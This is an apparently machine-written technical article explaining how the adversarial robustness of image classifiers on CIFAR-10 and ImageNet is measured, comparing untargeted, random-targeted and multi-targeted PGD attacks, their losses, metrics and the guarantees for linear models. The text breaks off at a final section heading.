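# Untargeted, random-targeted and multi-targeted attacks as tests of robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

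## How adversarial accuracy is measured

An image classifier, almost always a neural network, assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It can classify nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still misclassify the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. A model's adversarial robustness is its resistance to such inputs. To measure it, researchers run a program that searches for a small change to each test image that will make the model misclassify it. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under this attack, while clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered.

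Random testing would take less compute, but it finds rare failures only by luck. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attack searches for failures directly. It usually relies on white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters. Evaluators deliberately give the attacker this advantage because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

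For each image, the network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest logit. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change any logit, and most attacks use this information. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, a random-targeted attack aims for one wrong label drawn at random, and a multi-targeted attack aims for each wrong label in turn.

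### The images and the allowed change

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a test set of 10,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images. Attacks on it are slow, so evaluators often use only 1,000 of its test images. An attack that tries every wrong label has nine to try on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

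The attacker's changes also need a limit, since otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit is the perturbation radius ε, the most that any pixel value may change. At ε = 8/255, each colour value of each pixel may rise or fall by up to 8 units on the scale from 0 to 255, independently of the others. Older papers often write this as ε = 8, and some use the nearly equal 0.031.

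The usual radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models at those settings on the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses these values as reference points. Some earlier ImageNet work used 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) tested three models at that radius, and none classified more than 7.5% of images correctly under an untargeted attack. In the attacked images, the researchers saw what appeared to be parts of objects from other classes laid over the original. Such changes are perceptible, and they suspected that the radius was too large.

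*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even a radius of 8/255 is unrealistically strong for CIFAR-10, because simple detection programs can spot the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair objection about realism, but it matters less for comparing attacks on the same model, which only requires a common radius. An adversarial accuracy is meaningless without its radius, because at half the pixel scale an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

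### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that no allowed change can make the model misclassify. For $N$ test images $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$, and a model whose prediction for an image $x$ is $f(x)$, it is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)=y_n\ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

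Here δ is the change to the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. (The altered image must also stay on the pixel scale.)

The difficulty lies in the words "for every". A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Nobody can try them all. An attack $a$ returns just one candidate, $a(x_n)$, and the evaluator computes

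$$A_a(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_n))=y_n\big]$$

For every attack, $R(\varepsilon)\le A_a(\varepsilon)$, because each image counts at least as much in $A_a$ as in $R$. If no allowed change to an image fools the model, then the attack's change does not fool it either, so an image that counts 1 in $R$ also counts 1 in $A_a$. An image counts 1 in $A_a$ but 0 in $R$ when an adversarial example exists and the attack fails to find one.

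A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer. After a failed attack, the accuracy figure cannot show whether no adversarial example exists or the search was too weak to find one. Adding test images reduces the sampling error in clean accuracy, which can be in either direction, but it does not reduce the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is.

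Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished two kinds of risk in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the model's expected loss on the worst allowed version of each image. The surrogate risk is its expected loss on the version that a particular attack finds. They called the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. When the loss counts errors, obscurity is the measured adversarial accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. A defence with high obscurity still has adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

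Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how a defence is attacked. One competition-winning defence passed ImageNet images through a network that removed suspected adversarial noise before classification. Its inventors had tested it by attacking the classifier alone and then feeding the resulting images to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under that test at a radius of 2/255, but 0% when they attacked the noise remover and classifier together as a single network.

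They found that at least one defence held up. A CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked images kept 47% accuracy against a gradient-based attack at 8/255. On only 0.2% of images did that attack fail and one that used no gradients succeed. This suggests that the true figure was not far below 47%, but the evidence comes from only two attacks, and the inequality above allows any lower value. Verification programs can sometimes compute the exact value, but as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019, the computation is often infeasible even for networks of modest size.

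### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the model is wrong with a smooth quantity, the surrogate loss, which rises as the model comes closer to an error. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of the procedure. The common version runs as follows for each image.

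1. Store the unaltered image as the worst case found so far.
2. Pick a random starting point inside the allowed range around the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
5. Project: put any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
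6. Ask the model for its prediction. If it is wrong, store this altered image as the new worst case and stop.
7. If it is right, go back to line 3 until the planned number of steps is used up, then go back to line 2 for a restart, until the planned number of restarts is used up too.

Lines 3 to 5 make up the update rule

$$x^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \hat L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

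where $\hat L$ is the surrogate loss. Take a pixel value of 120 and a radius of 8 units, so that the value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125, the step size is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 127, then to 129, which is outside the range, and the projection returns it to 128. The same thing happens to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Although the name speaks of descent, the attack climbs.

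*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. Its CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one large step from the unaltered image. It fell to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. All these percentages are upper bounds on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack at 8/255, so only the lowest is useful for estimating it.

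They also gave a reason to trust PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points on a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs than PGD does. The experiment does show that restarts of one attack with one loss tend to reach similar results, but they could all miss the same worse inputs because they use the same loss.

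Two surrogate losses are in common use. For an image with correct class $y$ and $C$ classes in all, they are

$$\hat L_{\text{CE}}=-z_y+\log\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{z_i}\qquad\text{(cross-entropy)}$$

$$\hat L_{\text{margin}}=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i\qquad\text{(margin)}$$

Cross-entropy is also the usual loss for training classifiers. It equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability that the model gives to the correct class. The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the model makes an error, whereas no fixed threshold on cross-entropy separates errors from correct predictions.

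A model with three classes shows how the margin loss and cross-entropy can disagree. Suppose that on one image the correct class has logit 2.0 and both wrong classes have 1.9. The model classifies this image correctly, with a margin loss of −0.1 and a cross-entropy of about 1.03. On a second image, the correct class still has 2.0, but one wrong class has 2.1 and the other −10. The model misclassifies this image, and the margin loss rises to +0.1, but the cross-entropy falls to about 0.74. Maximizing cross-entropy would therefore select the first image, which the model classifies correctly. In practice, Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. On particular models, the choice of loss can greatly affect the measured accuracy, as can the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

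### Counting the worst case for each image

Different attacks often make a model misclassify different images. Suppose a model correctly classifies nine of the ten images in a test set before any attack. Attack A makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6. A tick in the table marks a correct classification.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
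|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| After attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| After attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Survives both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%. But between them the attacks fooled the model on images 1 to 6, and counting an image as robust only if it survives both gives 30%. This is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If image 7 has an adversarial example that neither attack found, the true figure is at most 20%.

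The evaluator cannot calculate the combined figure from the two averages and has to keep the results for each image. If attack B had broken the same four images as A, the combined figure would have been 50%, but if it had broken images 5 to 8, the figure would have been 10%. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks and then averaging. Accuracy calculated this way can never be higher than accuracy under the strongest single attack.

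The gain from combining attacks varies widely between models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the attacks individually left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. The defence's clean accuracy was also 79.28%, so the third attack broke nothing, and an evaluator who ran only that attack would have reported no loss of accuracy. On an ImageNet model at 4/255, the individual accuracies were 31.0%, 27.7%, 28.4% and 46.8%, and the combined accuracy was 27.6%, only 0.1 points below the best attack. Carlini and colleagues had likewise observed that the strongest attack alone often comes close to the combined result. The main benefit of running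 several attacks is protection if one of them fails badly, since nobody knows beforehand which one will.

Recent measurements show the same bias in a milder form. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet models at 4/255 under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. One model scores 42.3% under PGD and 38.8% under AutoAttack. The gap differs between models, so a single attack can also rank them in the wrong order. A Wide-ResNet leads a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trails it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack difference is only seven images, too few to show which model is better, but the Wide-ResNet no longer has the clear lead it had under PGD.

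### Adversarial training, TRADES and gradient masking

Most models that hold up under strong attack come from adversarial training, in which the developers attack the training images and teach the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

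where θ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the training loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. For CIFAR-10 they ran seven PGD steps of 2 units on each image at a radius of 8 units. Every attack step costs another pass through the network, and so the method is slow: Qin and colleagues needed 36 hours on 128 specialised processor cores to train one ImageNet model with 30 steps per image.

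TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error comes from images that the model gets wrong unaltered, and the boundary error comes from images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The training loss has a term for each. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, in the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p(x))$, which penalises the difference between the model's class probabilities for the attacked and clean images. Developers set the weight β to trade clean accuracy against robustness.

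Both methods depend on an attack during training, and an attack with too few steps can produce a model that only looks robust. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with different numbers of PGD steps and tested them with a strong attack that targeted every wrong label in turn. The models trained with one or two steps had clean accuracies of about 84% but an adversarial accuracy of 0.0%. Adversarial accuracy was 45.91% with four steps and 46.14% with sixteen. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already explained why single-step training fails. The loss surface becomes sharply curved near each training image, so following the gradient there produces weak perturbations, and the model trains on those.

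This is a case of gradient masking, a term that dates back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients lead the attack in the wrong direction or stop it from making progress. Masking can be deliberate or accidental, for instance when a preprocessing step has no gradient or random noise obscures the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on such effects.

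Large logits are enough to cause it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \hat L_{\text{CE}}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero and the computer rounds the result to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under their full suite of attacks. Dividing all the logits by a constant was alone enough to make PGD far more effective, although it changes none of the model's predictions.

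Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack and a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. In either case, the most likely explanation is that the gradients give the normally stronger attack poor search directions, and the evaluator should distrust the accuracy measured with that attack.

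## What untargeted, random-targeted and multi-targeted attacks measure

Gradient masking makes an attack miss errors it was built to find. An attack can also miss errors that are outside its search. For example, an attack that targets one wrong label may fail on an image where targeting a different label would have succeeded. The choice of target therefore affects both the measured robustness and how to interpret it.

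### Losses, success criteria and metrics

Untargeted, random-targeted and multi-targeted attacks can all use logit differences as their loss. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, a wrong class $i$ and a change δ, the logit difference is

$$D_i(\delta)=z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)$$

The logit difference $D_i$ is the logit of class $i$ minus the logit of the correct class. The model makes an error exactly when $D_i$ is positive for at least one incorrect class. Qin and colleagues defined the attacks using logit differences rather than cross-entropy because the resulting attacks led to lower adversarial accuracy in their tests.

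| Attack | What it maximises | When it succeeds on an image | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $\max_{i\neq y}D_i(\delta)$, in one search | The model predicts any wrong label | Adversarial accuracy |
| Random-targeted | $D_r(\delta)$, for one wrong label $r$ drawn at random | The model predicts $r$ | Attack success rate |
| Multi-targeted | $D_i(\delta)$ for every wrong label $i$, in separate searches | Any of the searches produces an error | Adversarial accuracy |

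An untargeted attack uses the margin loss, which targets the wrong class with the highest logit at each step, so the target can change during the search. A random-targeted attack keeps the label $r$ fixed throughout the search. A multi-targeted attack also fixes the label within each search, but it runs searches for all the wrong labels and counts any misclassification as a success.

Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the multi-targeted attack under that name, describe it as an untargeted attack with an alternative surrogate loss. The targets are only a means of finding an error. Accuracy under either an untargeted or a multi-targeted attack is therefore an estimate of the true robust accuracy, while the success rate of a random-targeted attack estimates a different quantity.

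### Attack success rate is not the complement of accuracy

After a random-targeted attack, the model may give an image its correct label, the target label or some third label. The attack success rate is the share of images given the target label, and accuracy is the share given the correct label. Suppose the model labels 60 of 100 attacked images correctly, 5 as the target and 35 as something else. The attack success rate is 5% and the accuracy is 60%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 95%, which overstates accuracy because it treats the 35 images with a third label as correct.

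Readers of published results can easily make the mistake of subtracting a random-targeted attack's success rate from 100% to get robust accuracy. One of the ImageNet models that Qin and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 69.2%, and random-targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded 0.5% of the time. Subtraction would give a robust accuracy of 99.5%, far above the model's accuracy on unaltered photographs.

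Third labels arise in two ways. The model gives some images a wrong label before the attack, and that label doesn't change. Other images get a third label during the search, because $D_r$ compares the target only with the correct class. If the correct class has a logit of 2.0, the target 2.1 and a third class 2.4, then $D_r$ is positive but the model predicts the third class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rule this out by minimising $\max_{i\neq r}z_i-z_r$, which compares the target with the highest-scoring other class and is negative only when the model predicts the target.

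The choice of images also affects the success rate. *JMA* (2024) reports the share of attacked images that end up in the target class. For ordinary classifiers, it uses 200 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and gives each a random target. A success rate over the whole test set is a different measure, because that set also includes images that the model misclassifies without any attack.

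An evaluator can instead report accuracy under a random-targeted attack, counting every image that the model still labels correctly. Like accuracy under any attack, this is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but it may be very loose.

### Best, average and worst case over targets

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the model classify it as each target class, without setting a perturbation radius. They summarised the results as three cases. The average case uses a target chosen at random from the wrong labels, the best case uses the target that was easiest to reach, and the worst case uses the hardest. The cases are named from the attacker's point of view, so the best case matters most to someone defending the model.

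Let $d_i$ be the smallest radius at which some allowed change makes the model predict class $i$.

- If the smallest $d_i$ is at most ε, an adversarial example exists, and a perfect untargeted or multi-targeted attack finds one.
- The share of wrong labels with $d_i\le\varepsilon$ is the chance that a perfect random-targeted attack succeeds.
- If even the largest $d_i$ is at most ε, the attacker can obtain any label at will.

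Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The largest pixel change they needed, averaged over images, was 2.3 units out of 255 in the best case, 3.3 in the average case and 4.8 in the worst case. The best-case mean slightly overstates the attack's strength, because the network's clean accuracy was 80% and images it already misclassifies need no change. Even the worst-case mean is well inside the usual radius of 8 units. On a network this weak, an attacker can reach most labels on most images, so the choice of target label makes little difference, but it matters on robust models, where few labels are within reach.

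The choice of target also tends to matter more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, the average target was about twice as far away as the easiest one, measured by Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes). On ImageNet, the average target was three times as far away as the easiest one, and the least likely class was seven times as far.

Carlini and Wagner did not study untargeted attacks. In a footnote, they described an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every class and taking the closest result. The multi-targeted attack returns to running a targeted attack for every class.

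### What a perfect search would find

Suppose that every search found the true maximum of its loss. The untargeted and multi-targeted attacks would then agree on every image, because the order in which one takes two maxima makes no difference:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{i\neq y}D_i(\delta)\;=\;\max_{i\neq y}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_i(\delta)$$

The left side is the untargeted attack, which searches once over all changes and considers every wrong class at each point. The right side is the multi-targeted attack, which searches separately for each class and keeps the best result. Both sides are positive exactly when an adversarial example exists, so both attacks would return the true robust accuracy.

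A random-targeted attack tests only one of the terms on the right, $\max_\delta D_r(\delta)$. If that term is negative while another is positive, the attack can fail on an image that has an adversarial example. Accuracy under a perfect random-targeted attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker can make a model assign any of 5 of the 999 wrong labels to an ImageNet photograph. The model is not robust on this photograph, since any of the five would be an error, but a random target has only a 5/999 (0.5%) chance of being one of them. An evaluator would have to try about 130 different random labels to have a better than 50% chance of including at least one of the five.

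Two very different models can also have the same success rate. Suppose model A has five reachable wrong labels on every image, while model B has fifty on a tenth of its images and none on the rest. Perfect random-targeted attacks succeed 0.5% of the time on both. The true robust accuracy is 0% for model A and 90% for model B (assuming model B classifies the unaltered images correctly). The success rate measures how many labels are reachable on average, not how they are spread over the images.

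Some papers use "multi-targeted" for an average of this kind. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a "multi-targeted attack success rate", the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the designated target, averaged over all target classes. A perfect attack on the photograph with five reachable labels would score 0.5% by that definition, but it would count as a full success under the definition of Qin and colleagues, which requires the attack to reach only one target.

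Because real searches are imperfect, only part of this ordering is guaranteed in practice. A multi-targeted attack includes a search for whichever label the random-targeted attack draws. If the evaluator reuses that run, accuracy under the multi-targeted attack cannot be higher than under the random-targeted one. The untargeted and multi-targeted attacks run different searches, so either can give the lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that an untargeted attack is in theory strictly easier than a targeted one, but that targeting each wrong class sometimes works better in practice. They recommend trying both because many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and the two are not exact opposites.

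### The harder task and the harder claim

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. When a model assigns an image the attacker's chosen target label, it also misclassifies the image, so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack. But an attacker who can cause some error may still be unable to produce a particular label.

If no allowed change makes the model predict a wrong label, then none makes it predict any particular wrong label $r$. But a model that resists attacks toward one target label may still be vulnerable to attacks toward others, so untargeted robustness is harder to establish.

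Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that most papers evaluate whichever result is stronger. Attack papers aim for a chosen target, and defence papers report accuracy against untargeted attacks. A defence paper that reports only a low success rate for targeted attacks makes a weaker claim than one that reports high accuracy against untargeted attacks.

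Targeted robustness is a weaker claim than untargeted robustness, but it is sometimes useful. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) treats it as a relaxed condition that is practical when computing resources are limited. It also suits cases where only one kind of error does harm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, whose developers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so the threat determines the target. A randomly drawn label has no such justification. Its success rate is a coherent measure of how well an attacker can force one particular label when every wrong label is equally likely to be the one needed, but it doesn't measure whether the model can be made to err at all.

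### A worked example with one input

A model with a single input value and three classes is enough to separate failures of the question from failures of the search. Let the unaltered input be 0, the allowed range run from −1 to 1, and the correct class be class 0. The logit differences are

$$z_1-z_0=-1+0.5x,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1-1.2x$$

At $x=0$, classes 1 and 2 both trail the correct class by 1, and the model is right. Class 1 gains on the correct class as $x$ rises, but still trails by 0.5 at the right end. Class 2 gains as $x$ falls and overtakes the correct class at $x\approx-0.83$, just before the left end, so it is the only class an attack can reach.

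The margin loss is the higher of the two lines. It forms a V with its lowest point at 0, and a gradient search climbs whichever side it starts on.

| Search | Starting point | End point | $z_1-z_0$ at the end | $z_2-z_0$ at the end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | Right of 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.2 | Class 0 (correct) |
| Margin loss | Left of 0 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.2 | Class 2 (error) |
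| Target class 1 | Anywhere | 1 | −0.5 | −2.2 | Class 0 (correct) |
| Target class 2 | Anywhere | −1 | −1.5 | +0.2 | Class 2 (error) |

A random starting point lies left of 0 half the time, so one untargeted run succeeds with probability 50%. At least one of two runs succeeds with probability $1-0.5^2=75\%$. A multi-targeted attack also takes two runs, one for each wrong class, and always succeeds, because the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point.

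A random-targeted attack also succeeds half the time, but for a different reason. If the randomly drawn target is class 1, no search can succeed, however many starting points the evaluator tries. The untargeted attack fails because of its search, so more starting points can bring its success rate as close to 100% as the evaluator likes.

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies the same weakness in the margin loss. Its maximum uses only one rival class at each step, and the classes it leaves out may lead to better adversarial examples. To the right of 0, the gradient comes entirely from class 1, so it doesn't show that class 2 would win at the other end.

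Cross-entropy depends on every class and does somewhat better here. Its lowest point is at $x\approx0.51$ instead of 0, so a single run succeeds about 76% of the time and fails only when it starts to the right of that point.

Gowal and colleagues motivated their attack with a picture of this kind, and drew a more extreme version in which two untargeted runs succeed only 25% of the time. Each run then succeeds with a probability of about 13%, so an evaluator would need about 32 restarts for a 99% chance of finding the error, while two targeted runs would still be enough.

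### The guarantee for linear models

The worked example is a case of a theorem that Gowal and colleagues proved. The theorem applies when the logits are linear functions of the pixel values throughout the allowed range and that range is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. (The usual range, with a separate limit on each pixel value, is convex.) Under these conditions, a multi-targeted attack with one run for each of the $C-1$ wrong classes finds the allowed input with the highest margin loss, so it finds an adversarial example if one exists.

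The proof has three steps.

1. Write the logits as $z_i=w_i\cdot x+b_i$, where $w_i$ holds the weights that class $i$ gives to the pixels and $b_i$ is a constant. The difference of two linear functions is linear, so
$$D_i(\delta)=D_i(0)+(w_i-w_y)\cdot\delta$$
2. A gradient search on a linear function over a convex range cannot stall early. If some allowed point has a higher value than the current one, then the straight line to it stays inside the range and the function rises steadily along it. There is always a way up until the search reaches the maximum.
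3. The margin loss is the largest of the $D_i$. Its maximum over all allowed inputs is therefore the largest of the $C-1$ separate maxima, because the two maxima can change places as before. The runs have found all of these, and the best of them is the maximum of the margin loss.

With a limit of ε on each pixel value, it is possible to write down the end point of each run. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight in $w_i-w_y$, and the logit difference becomes

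$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_i(\delta)=D_i(0)+\varepsilon\,\|w_i-w_y\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the weights. (The formula leaves out the ends of the pixel scale, which make the range smaller but keep it convex.) In the worked example it gives $-1+0.5=-0.5$ for class 1 and $-1+1.2=0.2$ for class 2. A PGD run with a radius of 8 units and a step size of 2 gets there within eight steps from any starting point.

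Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee, even on a linear model. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and so is the cross-entropy of a linear model. When PGD climbs a convex loss, its starting point determines which part of the allowed region's boundary it reaches, and another part may have a higher loss. Extra restarts raise the chance of finding the highest loss but don't guarantee it.

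The theorem's optimum is an optimum of the margin loss. A different input may have the highest cross-entropy, but this doesn't matter for measuring accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues measured the size of the effect on a million random linear models. Each model had a single input with an unaltered value of 0 and a perturbation radius of 1, and all weights and constants were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The class with the highest logit at 0 counted as correct. Among the models where an error was possible, with three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found the error 96.16% of the time, while the multi-targeted attack always finds it.

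PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was reachable and every time when both were. With both reachable, each logit difference is negative at 0 and turns positive at one end. If they turn positive at the same end, both lines slope the same way and every run goes to that end. If they turn positive at opposite ends, both ends are errors, so a run succeeds at either one. The two percentages together imply that about half the attackable cases had only one reachable wrong class.

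When the simulation had more classes, Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD as many restarts as there were wrong classes. PGD did worse as the number of reachable classes fell, and they called having few reachable classes the hallmark of good classifiers. If the pattern carries over to image models, an untargeted attack overstates robustness most for the models that are hardest to fool. The percentages do not carry over, because they depend on how the simulation draws its weights, and an image has thousands of inputs instead of one.

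### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem also applies to a nonlinear network if the network is linear within the allowed range around the image. Gowal and colleagues state this local version separately, and there is some evidence that robust networks come close to meeting this condition. Qin and colleagues compared the loss at an altered image with the loss predicted from the gradient at the unaltered image, and recorded the largest discrepancy within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, this discrepancy was around 10 for networks whose adversarial training used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. This evidence is indirect because they measured the cross-entropy loss, while the theorem concerns the logits.

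Gowal and colleagues examined the logits by collecting their gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images. In a perfectly linear model, the gradient of a given logit is the same at every point. On the three CIFAR-10 models they tested, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, more so than on models for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But random points may make a model look more linear than it is. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) found that the gradients of robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks hardly changed along random directions, but changed more along the gradient direction, which is the kind of direction attacks follow.

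Three MNIST models provide a small test of the theory. On the two larger, less linear models, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack with equal compute, reducing accuracy to 88.49% and 91.98%, compared with 88.89% and 92.96% for the multi-targeted attack. On the smaller, more linear model, the multi-targeted attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for PGD. This pattern is consistent with the theorem, but there are only three models and the differences are at most a percentage point. On trained CIFAR-10 networks, the multi-targeted attack is usually stronger.

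Gowal and colleagues describe where the guarantee fails by considering the set of all logits that the model can produce from allowed inputs. If the allowed inputs form a convex set, this set of logits is also convex for a linear model. It may not be convex for a nonlinear network, in which case the multi-targeted attack has no provable advantage.

Their counterexample has two input values, three classes and linear logits, but the range of allowed inputs is not convex. In one arrangement, the worst input is in the top right corner, and optimizing the margin loss reaches it from more starting points than attacking each target separately. After a slight shift of the input, the reverse is true, so neither attack is better in general.

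A network with one input can show how the margin loss performs better. Suppose the logit differences take the following values and vary linearly between them, and the unaltered input is 0.

| $x$ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1-z_0$ | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| $z_2-z_0$ | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Margin loss | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The margin loss rises throughout from left to right, so every untargeted run ends at 1, where the model predicts class 2. A run that targets class 1 stops at 0.5, where the model still classifies the input correctly. A run that targets class 2 succeeds if it starts to the right of 0, but if it starts to the left, it moves to −1 and fails. Judged by their end points, the two targeted runs together succeed half the time, while a single untargeted run always succeeds. No run can make the model predict class 1, but the rising logit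 of class 1 keeps the margin loss increasing where the logit of class 2 dips, so the untargeted search continues to the right.

The proof above needs the logit differences to rise without interruption as the input moves towards their maximum. This holds for linear models, and Gowal and colleagues note that the proof also extends to models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. They also suggest that a convex set of logits is enough for the guarantee, even when the network is not linear, but this is slightly too strong. PGD moves through pixel values, not logits, and a network's logits can cover a convex set along a path that doubles back on itself. A search that reaches the turning point stalls because no small change to the input increases the logit difference.

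Since either loss can fail where the other succeeds, Gowal and colleagues also tried an attack that alternates between them. On CIFAR-10, this adds one run with the margin loss to every nine targeted runs, which increases the computation by about 11%.

### The cost, and the likeliest targets as a shortcut

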